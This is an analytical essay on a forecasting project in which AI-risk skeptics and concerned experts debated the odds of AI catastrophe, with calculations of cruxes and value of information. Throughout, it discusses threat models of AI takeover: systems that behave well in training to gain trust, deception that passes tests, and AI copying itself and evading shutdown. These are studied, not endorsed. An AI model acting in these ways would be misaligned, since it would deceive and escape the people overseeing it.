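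Nearly all of Wesley's worry came from two unsolved problems: how to supervise AI whose work people can't check, and how to prevent it from behaving well in training only as a means to other ends. Wesley thought humanity would be fine if researchers solved both, and that its chances were about even if they didn't. Someone who judges that researchers have a 40% chance of failing, and accepts Wesley's estimate of even odds if they do, arrives at a 20% risk, which is also the camp's final median.

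The other concerned participants relied on this premise almost as heavily. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, there were a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change.

### Competition rewards haste

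Safe methods help only if developers use them. Riley argued that a company will accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it has a larger chance of becoming very rich, since it keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger. The risks also add up across companies. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. Teshi thought that the leading laboratories were already "reckless" and were leaving out simple safety measures that they could afford.

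James, a skeptic, compared humanity to an immune system. He argued that people will react if an AI does something bad, so an early accident may make a later disaster less likely. Riley answered that "regulation usually happens years after the first problems arise", and pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons and the slow response to climate change. These cases only partly support Riley, because efforts to stop nuclear proliferation have had some effect, as Riley conceded, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The premise that society will respond too slowly was also the one on which the concerned participants proved most willing to change their minds, as their reaction to the news in the spring of 2023 showed.

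*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the premise harder to rebut by treating states as the competitors. It predicts that the most powerful systems will be built "at the behest of states seeking to expand their international influence". James was counting on governments to restrain companies, but a government has less reason to do so if it is also in the race.

### Many things have to go right

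Teshi called the resulting style of reasoning *default-failure*. For example, survival might require that researchers find safe methods in time, that leading developers use them, and that nobody else builds a dangerous system first. If each of these has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The skeptics instead multiplied the probabilities of the steps required for extinction. If there are four steps with a 20% chance each, the probability of extinction is 0.16%.

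Both calculations are valid, but their results conflict, because the probabilities of survival and extinction must add up to 100%, and 34% and 0.16% do not. At least one list must include a step that isn't necessary for its outcome, or a badly wrong probability. The concerned participants would remove any step that requires the AI to be hostile, because instrumental convergence makes hostility unnecessary. A skeptic would deny that survival depends on solving alignment, because an AI with odd goals might leave people alone.

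Wesley and Blake, a skeptic, ran into this problem on a call. Blake said that current safeguards did not look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that," Wesley replied. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a vast number of outcomes that nobody had imagined, and Blake thought this might be fair. Wesley then asked why people should end up fine in nearly all of those, given that a random rearrangement of the universe's atoms would almost never contain any people. The question is good, but the illustration is poor because the future starts from a world with eight billion people who want to stay alive.

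The argument so far also leads only to AI taking control, but the forecasts were about something close to extinction. Flint, a skeptic, thought an AI was more likely to exploit people than exterminate them. Kim saw a tension, since "the more powerful the AGI is, the less it needs to exterminate us", while a weaker one would have more reason to try but be more likely to fail. When Pascal, from the concerned camp, asked whether it would matter if extermination took less than 0.1% of an AI's resources, Flint said it would.

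Pascal then estimated when it might be that cheap. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times larger, and Pascal thought extermination would probably still cost more than 0.1% unless radical new technologies appeared. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times larger, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that 0.1% would be enough. These are guesses too, but the exchange is one of the few in which members of both camps agreed on a fact that would change their views.

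### A restatement from 2025

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates the case as a dilemma. If AGI arrives and is misaligned, an AI takeover is likely, because disempowering humanity would help with a wide range of misaligned goals. If it is aligned, it will do what people ask, and some of them may use it to cause a catastrophe. To the objection that an AI would usually gain more from specialised work than from a general pursuit of power, the paper replies that the extra benefits of enormous power over moderate power would probably be large enough to matter. This is close to Wesley's reply to Eve.

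The first half of the dilemma is easier to defend than the participants' argument because it assumes that misaligned AGI arrives, and it predicts a takeover but not necessarily extinction. For the same reasons, its "likely" can't be compared directly with the camp's 20%. It is also more cautious in tone. Its claim is that the link between misalignment and takeover should be taken seriously, "if not given a considerable credence".

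The larger change is the attention to misuse. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, a 3% chance that it would do so by accident, and a 0.5% chance that people would deliberately use AI to do so. Solving alignment would therefore have removed nearly all of the camp's worry. Someone who accepts both halves of the dilemma should expect it to remove less, because a system that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

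## The case for low risk, as the skeptics made it

The skeptics' forecasts of extinction by 2100 were much lower than the pessimists'. Their medians were 0.03% for people deliberately using AI to cause it, 0.02% for an AI causing it intentionally and 0.01% for an AI causing it by accident. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.02% risk from a 0.03% one, but misuse clearly made up a much larger share of the risk in the skeptics' forecasts than in the pessimists'.

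The skeptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would become powerful by 2100, and one of them wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power. They still thought extinction unlikely because so much else would have to happen, all within one lifetime.

### The chain argument

Three of the eleven skeptics named the number of steps to extinction as their main disagreement with the other camp. They had no agreed list, but their comments suggest something like this:

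1. Developers build an AI that can outdo people at everything it would need to overpower them.
2. The AI acquires goals that the survival of humanity would hinder.
3. It gains enough control over the physical world to act on those goals.
4. People, and other AIs, fail to stop it.
5. It kills everyone or nearly everyone before 2100.

If each of the five steps has a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. That is close to the skeptics' median, and no single step looks extreme. The total rises to 3% at 50% per step and to 19% at 72%, which is close to the concerned camp's median. Two people who differ by less than a factor of three on each step can therefore end up almost 200 times apart.

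A common objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI is far harder to control than people expect, and that each step has an 85% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each step taken alone still has a 25% chance (0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10%), but the chance of all five is now about 9%, some ninety times higher than if the steps were independent. The objection applies to anyone who estimated the steps separately and then multiplied, but not to someone who estimated each step given that the earlier ones had happened. Gus did speak of "conditional steps", though people find it hard to imagine a world where four alarming things have already happened and to estimate the fifth from there.

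Gus also gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and thought a few other skeptics would find that high. For the total risk to match the camp's median of 0.12%, the other steps in the chain must together have a probability below 1%. Gus's doubt that superintelligence would arrive by 2100 explains part of this low figure, but the AI would also have to fail nearly every time it tried.

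A chain of steps may also describe only one of several routes to extinction. Flint's list included AI with a large physical presence in people's lives, but an AI that works through human accomplices might not need one. The argument is sound only if every route passes through every step. Otherwise, the skeptic has to add up the probabilities of the different routes.

Listing many steps does not by itself support the skeptics, because the concerned participants described a chain of survival in which three safeguards had only a 34% chance of all holding. But that chain shows a high risk only if a failed safeguard means extinction. If humanity still survives 90% of the time after a failure, the risk falls from 66% to about 7%. For the risk to be as low as 0.12%, humanity would have to survive 99.8% of the time, so the skeptics need good reasons to think that people would survive even if the safeguards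 failed.

### Killing everyone

One reason the skeptics gave was that killing everybody is very hard. Their median forecasts were 1% for AI killing more than 60% of people and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. Dividing the second by the first suggests that they expected humanity to avoid an existential catastrophe about seven times out of eight even after a disaster that large. The same division for the concerned camp gives about three times out of eight. These figures are rough, since the medians may come from different people and an existential catastrophe could unfold more slowly, but the difference is large.

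Flint pointed out that people are resilient and live in very different places and conditions. Blake compared an AI's attitude to humans with the human attitude to cockroaches. People kill the ones in their homes, but nobody has tried to hunt down all the cockroaches on Earth, most of which live far from any house.

The comparison holds for an AI that would have to search for the last survivors, but it holds less well if people die as a side effect of something else, which is how humans wiped out many large mammals. Riley, from the concerned camp, expected an AI that had killed 60% of humanity to want the survivors' energy and materials too, and to harm them through its construction projects even if it ignored them. If a few scattered people survived, the outcome would still count as an existential catastrophe under FRI's definition unless their descendants eventually became numerous again.

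### Most goals are not murderous

Gus imagined a superintelligence that was happy to spend all its time on pure mathematics. Claire thought an AI was as likely to be benevolent as malevolent. Blake thought the concerned participants gave inflated forecasts because they found catastrophic futures far easier to imagine than benign ones.

This is a convincing argument against expecting malice from an AI, but instrumental convergence does not depend on malice. The skeptics therefore needed to show that most goals would leave people alone even after an AI had considered how to achieve them. Counting goals can't show that, because there are endless harmless goals and endless harmful ones, and training does not pick among them at random. The concerned participants' claim that most goals would benefit from human extinction has the same problem.

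A better argument assumes there will be many AIs. Kim suggested that AIs that wanted to survive would try to stop anyone from developing deadly ones. Stella, a concerned participant, made the point more fully when summarising the skeptics' case. If progress is smooth, the most capable AI will face many others that are nearly as capable and have their own interests to protect. They might keep it out of military computers and prefer to uphold the existing economic and political order. This makes the fourth step less likely even if some AIs have terrible goals.

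This argument depends on smooth progress, and on the other AIs not gaining more by joining in. Stella also thought somebody would eventually build a highly intelligent system with an unlimited goal. Safer systems would then help only if they could stop it, and those that developers made safe by restricting their abilities may be too limited to do so.

### Delay, and what people do with it

James thought developers would take longer than expected to build superintelligence, which would then take time to become misaligned and a long time after that to kill everyone. James would have given a substantially different answer about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Ash added that weapons, including any that an AI invents, are subject to the usual lag between invention and use.

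In follow-up interviews and written rationales, skeptics gave Rosenberg and colleagues more specific reasons to expect delay. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often master abstract reasoning before the physical skills of a small child. Some thought AI would run out of useful training data. Two said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

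Delay gives people time to react, and Hank expected them to restrain AI or shut it down if it became increasingly harmful. James thought AI experts underrated safeguards that were very good but imperfect. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, whether because of its cost, coordinated human decisions or something else. The median in the concerned group was 4%.

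People can only react to harm they can see, though. Each obvious failure in an early system would be a warning, but if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, the extra years may pass without any warning.

### What the skeptics expected instead

The skeptics tended to put more weight than the concerned participants on these outcomes:

- AI remains a tool, and changes the world much as the internet did.
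- AI acts more independently but does mostly good, because it shares human values or because human institutions or other AIs control it.
- People and AI gradually merge, in ways that fit none of the forecasting questions neatly.
- AI brings about the collapse of civilisation through war, mass death or economic disaster, but humanity recovers and then controls AI or does without it.
- Developers build powerful AI, but high costs or collective decisions prevent its wide use.

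The fourth of these is hardly reassuring. The median skeptic also gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's median. One skeptic called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, so many of them were placing the problem further in the future more than dismissing it.

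### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case for low risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades and with people still in control.

The skeptics divide AI progress into three stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Electric generators took about forty years to show up clearly in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop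 because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a largely separate argument about safety. They would rather limit the power AI systems have, whereas many researchers assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power and so try to give it good goals. Operators can limit each system to the access it needs, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs and use simpler, more reliable systems to supervise stronger ones. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

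Testing is a good answer to an AI that misunderstands instructions, but an AI that behaves well in order to gain trust would pass the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to help detect it. Their case against catastrophe depends heavily on these methods working.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. A speculative risk can still be large. Their essay gives no probability for catastrophic misalignment, leaves out military AI and aims to describe the median outcome. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe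 at 20% could accept that the median outcome is normal, so the essay alone doesn't support a figure like 0.12%.

### The reply from the concerned side

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users determine the speed of adoption. The same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Hospitals may be slow to buy software for detecting sepsis, but the reply cites a study which found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It also argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades spent developing self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, rather than a permanent limit.

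The doctors' use of AI shows that individuals can adopt it without waiting for their institutions. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, so this isn't evidence that power is shifting to AI. AI companies are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because these companies can use their own models for research immediately, with few regulators to satisfy. The AI Futures Project expects this to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems could help overcome the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

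Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), while the two teams were preparing a joint statement. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better technical design won't remove them. They cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* team. Its predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, while those about social effects mostly did not, as he conceded. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, but it matches what their theory predicts.

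*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't mean AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous growth, only much faster, so a slow start wouldn't show which view is right.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan later qualified the argument from slow adoption, writing that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They still oppose strict controls on the spread of AI, partly because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance by finding flaws in hospital and power-grid software before attackers do and by screening orders for synthetic DNA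 and other biological materials.

The same concession seems to apply to an AI that has escaped its developers' control, because it would not need anyone to adopt it either. In both cases, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defences outside the AI system can limit the damage. Their case therefore depends on somebody building those defences in time, and they describe governments' record on this so far as underwhelming.

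## How to measure whether a question is a crux

Some evidence on the points that divide the two camps will arrive by 2030, and FRI wanted to know in advance which evidence would matter. Even a question that sounds important is useless for this purpose if everyone already knows the answer or if no answer would change anyone's forecast of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each question by its *value of information* (VOI), which is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. For two people who disagree, they used the *value of discrimination* (VOD), which is how much the answer should shrink the disagreement.

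### What one person expects to learn

The calculation starts from three of a person's forecasts. P(U) is their forecast on the ultimate question, P(C) is the chance of a yes on the possible crux, and P(U|C) is the chance of catastrophe supposing that the crux has come out yes. Together they determine a fourth number, the chance of catastrophe after a no, because today's forecast has to be the average of the forecasts a person would hold after each answer:

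P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. That case contributes 0.35 × 28 = 9.8 percentage points to her 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance that AI doesn't show this by 2030, so her estimate in that case is 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

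To measure these changes, FRI used the *log score*, which rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With base-10 logarithms, a forecast of 20% scores −0.699 if the catastrophe happens and −0.097 if it doesn't. A forecast of 28% scores −0.553 and −0.143. Suppose Alice learns that the answer is yes and raises her forecast from 20% to 28%. Judged by her new forecast, the change has a 28% chance of raising her score by 0.146 and a 72% chance of lowering it by 0.046, for an average gain of 0.0080. The same calculation for a no gives 0.0027. Weighting the two gains by the chances of a yes (35%) and a no (65%) gives a VOI of about 0.0045.

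The average gain from switching is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q, it is

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

and VOI is the divergence that a person expects between their forecast after the answer and their forecast before it:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

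If neither answer would change the forecast, VOI is zero, however interesting the question is in itself.

A VOI of 0.0045 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The most informative question Alice could ask is the ultimate question itself. An infallible oracle's answer would move her probability to 100% with a 20% chance and to 0% with an 80% chance, for a VOI of 0.217. Her crux has 2.08% of that VOI. This share is the *percent of maximum* (POM), and it doesn't depend on the base of the logarithms.

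The questions that the concerned participants found most informative typically had a POM of about 2%. FRI also identified each person's own best question, and the median POM of these was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For example, a question would have a POM of about 9.5% for a skeptic whose forecast is 1% if it had a 20% chance of a yes, and a yes would raise the forecast to 3.37% while a no would lower it to 0.41%. These personal bests are probably overestimates, because when someone gives quick, rough answers to more than thirty questions, the highest score is likely to be partly due to error.

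Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. VOI alone does not reflect that judgement, because the divergence is nearly nine times as large for the move from 15% to 18%. The order reverses only when the divergences are expressed as shares of the maximum (POM), which are about 4.9% for the move to 0.2% and 0.8% for the move to 18%. POM is therefore the better measure to look at first for anyone who shares FRI's view of small probabilities.

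### The ceiling on low forecasts

The highest possible VOI for someone at 0.1% is 0.0034, about a seventieth of the 0.24 maximum for someone at 25%, because a person who is nearly certain expects to learn little, even from a source that is always right.

The same reasoning limits how likely a skeptic can think it is that they will become much more worried. Suppose a skeptic's forecast is 0.1%, they think the chance of it ever reaching 1% is q, and they will write it down when it first reaches 1%, or in 2100 if it never does. The number they expect to write down, on average, must be 0.1%, because if it were higher, they would already have a reason to raise today's forecast. The cases in which the forecast reaches 1% contribute at least q × 1% to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So q × 1% is at most 0.1%, and q is at most 10%.

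The chance that a forecaster assigns to ever reaching a higher forecast can't coherently exceed their current forecast divided by the higher one. For a skeptic at 0.12%, the chance of ever reaching the concerned median of 20% is at most 0.6%. The limit on moving down is much looser, and someone at 20% can coherently assign a chance of up to 82% to one day being at 2% or below. A concerned participant can therefore think they will probably end up much closer to the skeptics, but a skeptic who thought the reverse likely would be contradicting their own forecast.

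One skeptic ran into this rule during the project, after starting with a forecast of one in a hundred million. On a call, the participant guessed that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upwards. A forecast that will probably either rise or stay the same must already be too low, so the participant multiplied it by ten, and eventually settled on one in a million, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

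The ceiling applies only to what people expect, so a skeptic who is wrong about AI may still have to raise their forecast a hundredfold, and should be very surprised when it happens. But because of the ceiling, a low VOI among skeptics partly results from their low starting forecasts and is not good evidence that they are stubborn.

### Cruxes and red flags

In conversation, people often use "crux" for anything that would change their mind a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a *red flag* if it would greatly raise someone's forecast, however unlikely it is. They reserve "crux" for questions that matter once they account for how likely the event is.

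An example is their question about escalating warning shots, which asks whether AI will cause two disasters by 2030. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, must be at least ten times as bad on one of those measures. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if both disasters happened, but gave that only a 0.25% chance. Someone with those forecasts would have a VOI of about 0.7% of the maximum. If they gave the disasters a 5% chance instead, and would still raise their forecast to 1.3%, their VOI would be about 17% of the maximum.

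They could not coherently give the event a much higher probability, because at 7.7% the yes cases alone would account for their entire 0.1% forecast. If an event would multiply a person's forecast by thirteen, that person must think it has at most a one in thirteen chance of happening. Skeptics with tiny forecasts will therefore tend to have dramatic red flags and few strong cruxes.

A low value of information (VOI) is not a reason to stop watching for a red flag, just as a household is right to keep a smoke alarm even if it doesn't expect the alarm to go off tonight.

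How strong a crux a question is also depends on whose estimate of the event's likelihood is used. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recalculated the value of information (VOI) for the skeptics, keeping their updates but using the concerned group's probabilities for each event. One question was whether METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The skeptics' median VOI was about 120 times higher with the concerned group's probabilities than with their own. If the concerned group is right about how likely such a finding is, the skeptics can expect to learn far more from this question by 2030 than their own forecasts imply.

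### Whether the answer would bring two people closer

VOD is the distance between two people's forecasts now, minus the distance they should expect between them once they know the answer. FRI again used Kullback–Leibler divergence, but added D(p, q) and D(q, p) because the two usually differ. For two yes-or-no forecasts, the sum simplifies to the gap between the probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of the odds. A very low forecast therefore adds a lot to the distance even when the difference in percentage points is modest.

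The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so the calculation also needs a single probability that combines their estimates. FRI multiplied their odds, took the square root (giving the geometric mean) and converted the result back to a probability. This treats yes and no symmetrically, so the combined probabilities of the two answers add up to 100%.

FRI's main example is the METR question, as answered by Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes and Yael 31.5%. Their odds are 0.176 and 0.460, the geometric mean is 0.285, and the combined chance is 22.17%. The table adds the divergence to their forecasts of catastrophe:

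| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The expected divergence afterwards is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or 0.466. The VOD is therefore about 0.026, which is 5.35% of the present disagreement. The POM is also 5.35%, because the highest possible VOD is the whole of the present disagreement, reached when an answer makes the two people agree completely.

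Rosenberg and colleagues say that the gap between Blake and Yael should shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They seem to have calculated 21.48 by taking 5.35% off the raw gap, although that percentage applies to the divergence. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. The difference is small here, but the two scales are not interchangeable and could differ by more on other questions.

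Blake and Yael would move closer together if the answer were no, almost entirely because Yael's forecast would change. If the answer were yes, they would move further apart, because Yael's forecast would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02.

Even the modest expected reduction in the gap, to 21.7 points, depends on using a combined chance midway between Yael's and Blake's estimates, which neither of them holds. By Yael's own estimate of the chances, her forecast after the answer must average 22.9%, and Blake's hardly moves, so she should expect the gap to stay at about 22.7 points. With Blake's estimate of 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points.

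This holds for any pair. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, the average of their possible future gaps, counting direction, equals the present gap, so the average size of the gap can't be smaller than it is now. The same is true of the divergence because it is convex, which means that averaging two pairs of forecasts never produces a pair further apart than the originals on average. So VOD can be positive only if the two people give the crux different chances. A *convergent crux*, one expected to reduce disagreement, therefore always involves some disagreement about what will happen in the near term, which the answer then settles.

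Another of FRI's invented cases shows a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree about extinction almost entirely because they disagree about growth, and learning whether the growth happened should remove 99.3% of their disagreement about extinction.

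VOD is negative for a *divergent crux*, a question whose answer is expected to move people's forecasts further apart. FRI asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant, would drop from 30% to 15% after a yes and rise to 33.8% after a no. Claire, a skeptic whose forecast was practically zero, would not move either way. Riley gave a yes a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, for a combined chance of about 5%. A no is therefore likely and would move Riley further from Claire, so the expected divergence rises by 10.33%.

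### How far to trust the figures

All these calculations use P(U|not C), which FRI did not ask for but calculated from the other three numbers. When the crux is likely, small errors in those numbers produce larger errors in P(U|not C). For example, if someone puts P(U) at 20%, P(C) at 80% and P(U|C) at 21%, the implied P(U|not C) is 16%. If they had put P(U|C) at 22%, it would be 12%. FRI's software package for these measures, *voivod*, has a separate function for surveys that ask for all four numbers. Such a survey would better test whether people mean what their answers imply.

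Some participants gave probabilities that contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives the crux a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if the crux happens, must give catastrophe at least a 5% chance overall, so they can't also put it at 1%. FRI asked people to revise such answers and dropped the six sets, out of 647, that remained incoherent. It dropped seven more because they implied that catastrophe was either certain or impossible if the crux didn't happen. A low rate of contradictions suggests that participants were careful, though a careless answer can also be coherent by luck.

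Forecasters can also interpret a condition in two ways, such as the condition that the United States adopts strict AI rules. On a *causal* reading, they ask what effect the rules would have if everything else stayed the same, and might conclude that the risk would fall. On an *evidential* reading, they ask what else is likely to be true if the rules were adopted. Something alarming may have prompted the rules, in which case the risk might be higher even though the rules help.

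Rosenberg and colleagues believe, based on the written rationales, that most participants gave evidential answers. Xander, for example, would have lowered a forecast of 35% to about 25% if the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a year. Xander took such growth to mean that very powerful AI had arrived and had not killed everyone that year, and did not think the growth itself makes people safe.

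VOI is about learning, so the evidential reading is the right one. A high VOI therefore doesn't show whether an event would be good or bad, or whether a government should try to bring it about. The formula for P(U|not C) is also valid only on this reading. Suppose someone whose forecast for U is 20% thinks the rules have a 50% chance of being adopted, and that their adoption would be a sign of trouble, so the evidential answer is 24%. The implied forecast without the rules is then 16%. If the same person answers causally and says 17%, the formula returns 23%, which makes the absence of rules look like bad news when this person would consider it good news.

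People may also picture different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being switched off, a worried participant may imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic may imagine an event that barely meets the question's criteria. They would then seem to disagree about what the evidence means, even though they might react the same way to the actual event.

FRI asked two questions twice, first for ten minutes and later for about an hour, so we can check how stable the answers were. On the warning shots question, the median concerned participant's forecast if the question resolved yes was 37% the first time and 17% the second, so the disasters went from increasing worry to reducing it. Individual answers in the longer round ranged from 6% to 90%. On the METR question, the skeptics' median POM rose from 0.05% to 0.90%, though the wording was almost the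 same. Differences of that size between questions could therefore easily be noise.

The project also gave some weak evidence of how well people predict their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts because of the political reaction that spring. A general change in political mood may be better evidence than any single law, but VOI relies on people predicting how evidence would change their forecasts.

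FRI did not ask how people would respond to learning the answers to several questions at once. If one question is worth 2% of the maximum and another is worth 3%, the pair may be worth little more than 3% if they measure nearly the same thing, but it may also be worth more than 5%. For example, evidence that AI can copy itself and evidence that its developers can't control it might each move someone slightly, but together move them a great deal. So the finding that a top crux would close about 5% of the gap doesn't show how much the two sides would converge after seeing everything that happens by 2030.

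Each camp had only eleven people. To estimate how much the rankings depended on chance, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the same participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again. A few questions stayed near the top of the concerned group's list, but much of the skeptics' ranking was noise, and even their top question ranked above any given other question in only about three quarters of the draws. The 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant don't make the sample larger, because they combine the same 22 people. If six of the eleven people in a camp would ignore an answer, the median VOI is zero, even if the other five would change their minds completely.

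## Beyond 2030: timing, definitions and kinds of evidence

By FRI's measure, even one of the best questions due to be answered by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the camps. That leaves room for much of the dispute to be about what happens later, or about how to judge such things at all. One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, and FRI did so in a survey. The answers show that how much the two sides disagree depends heavily on the question.

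### Similar totals at different times

FRI counted six outcomes in the survey as bad. Three were human extinction, whether through misuse of AI, an AI's intent or an accident. In the fourth, AI or people using it cut the population to below half its 2023 level. In the other two, most people survive but well-being collapses, either because people use AI to do great harm (for instance, by setting up a global surveillance state) or because AI causes the collapse without anyone directing it to. FRI measured well-being by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, and counted a collapse if the median country fell below 4. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

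These are the median chances of at least one bad outcome:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' median forecasts for the three periods add up to 39.6%, although their median for the whole thousand years is 30%. These figures are consistent because the median can come from a different person each time. Suppose one skeptic gives 8%, 12% and 0% for the three periods, another gives 8%, 2% and 20%, and a third gives 1%, 12% and 20%. The medians are 8%, 12% and 20%, which add up to 40%, but the three people's totals are 20%, 30% and 33%, with a median of 30%. One person's forecasts for the three periods can also add up to more than their total if they think well-being might collapse more than once.

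In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said that both camps were worried about AI but disagreed strongly about when the danger would come. The 80,000 Hours newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reported that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

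The totals are close partly because two disagreements offset each other. If the world reaches 2100 without a bad outcome, the medians imply a further risk of about 24% for the skeptics, roughly three times the concerned camp's 8%. The concerned participants seem to expect the outcome to be decided this century, and 1% is a very confident forecast for a period of more than eight hundred years.

The two camps may also have had different disasters in mind. The skeptics' medians for the six outcomes before 2100 add up to about 7.6%, of which 6.5 points are for collapses in well-being and less than 0.1 for extinction. The concerned camp's medians add up to 23.5%, of which 15.5 points are for extinction. FRI did not ask for this breakdown after 2100, so the skeptics' 30% could be mostly surveillance states and the concerned camp's 40% mostly extinction.

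These forecasts are also rough guesses. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, though they did much worse than when forecasting two years ahead. Nobody has comparable evidence about forecasts for the year 2800. People with no idea what will happen by then might well answer 30% or 40%, so two groups of them would appear to agree.

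It seems safe to conclude that most of the skeptics don't consider AI harmless in the long run. The similarity between 30% and 40% is much weaker evidence that the skeptics share the other camp's view of the danger.

### Is it the date or the definition?

The thousand-year question covers more time and more kinds of disaster than the ultimate question. The last column of this table shows the strength of evidence, as a Bayes factor, needed to move the median skeptic to the concerned group's median.

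| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 200 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | about 47 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | about 6.5 |
| Any of the six by 3023 | 30% | 40% | about 1.6 |

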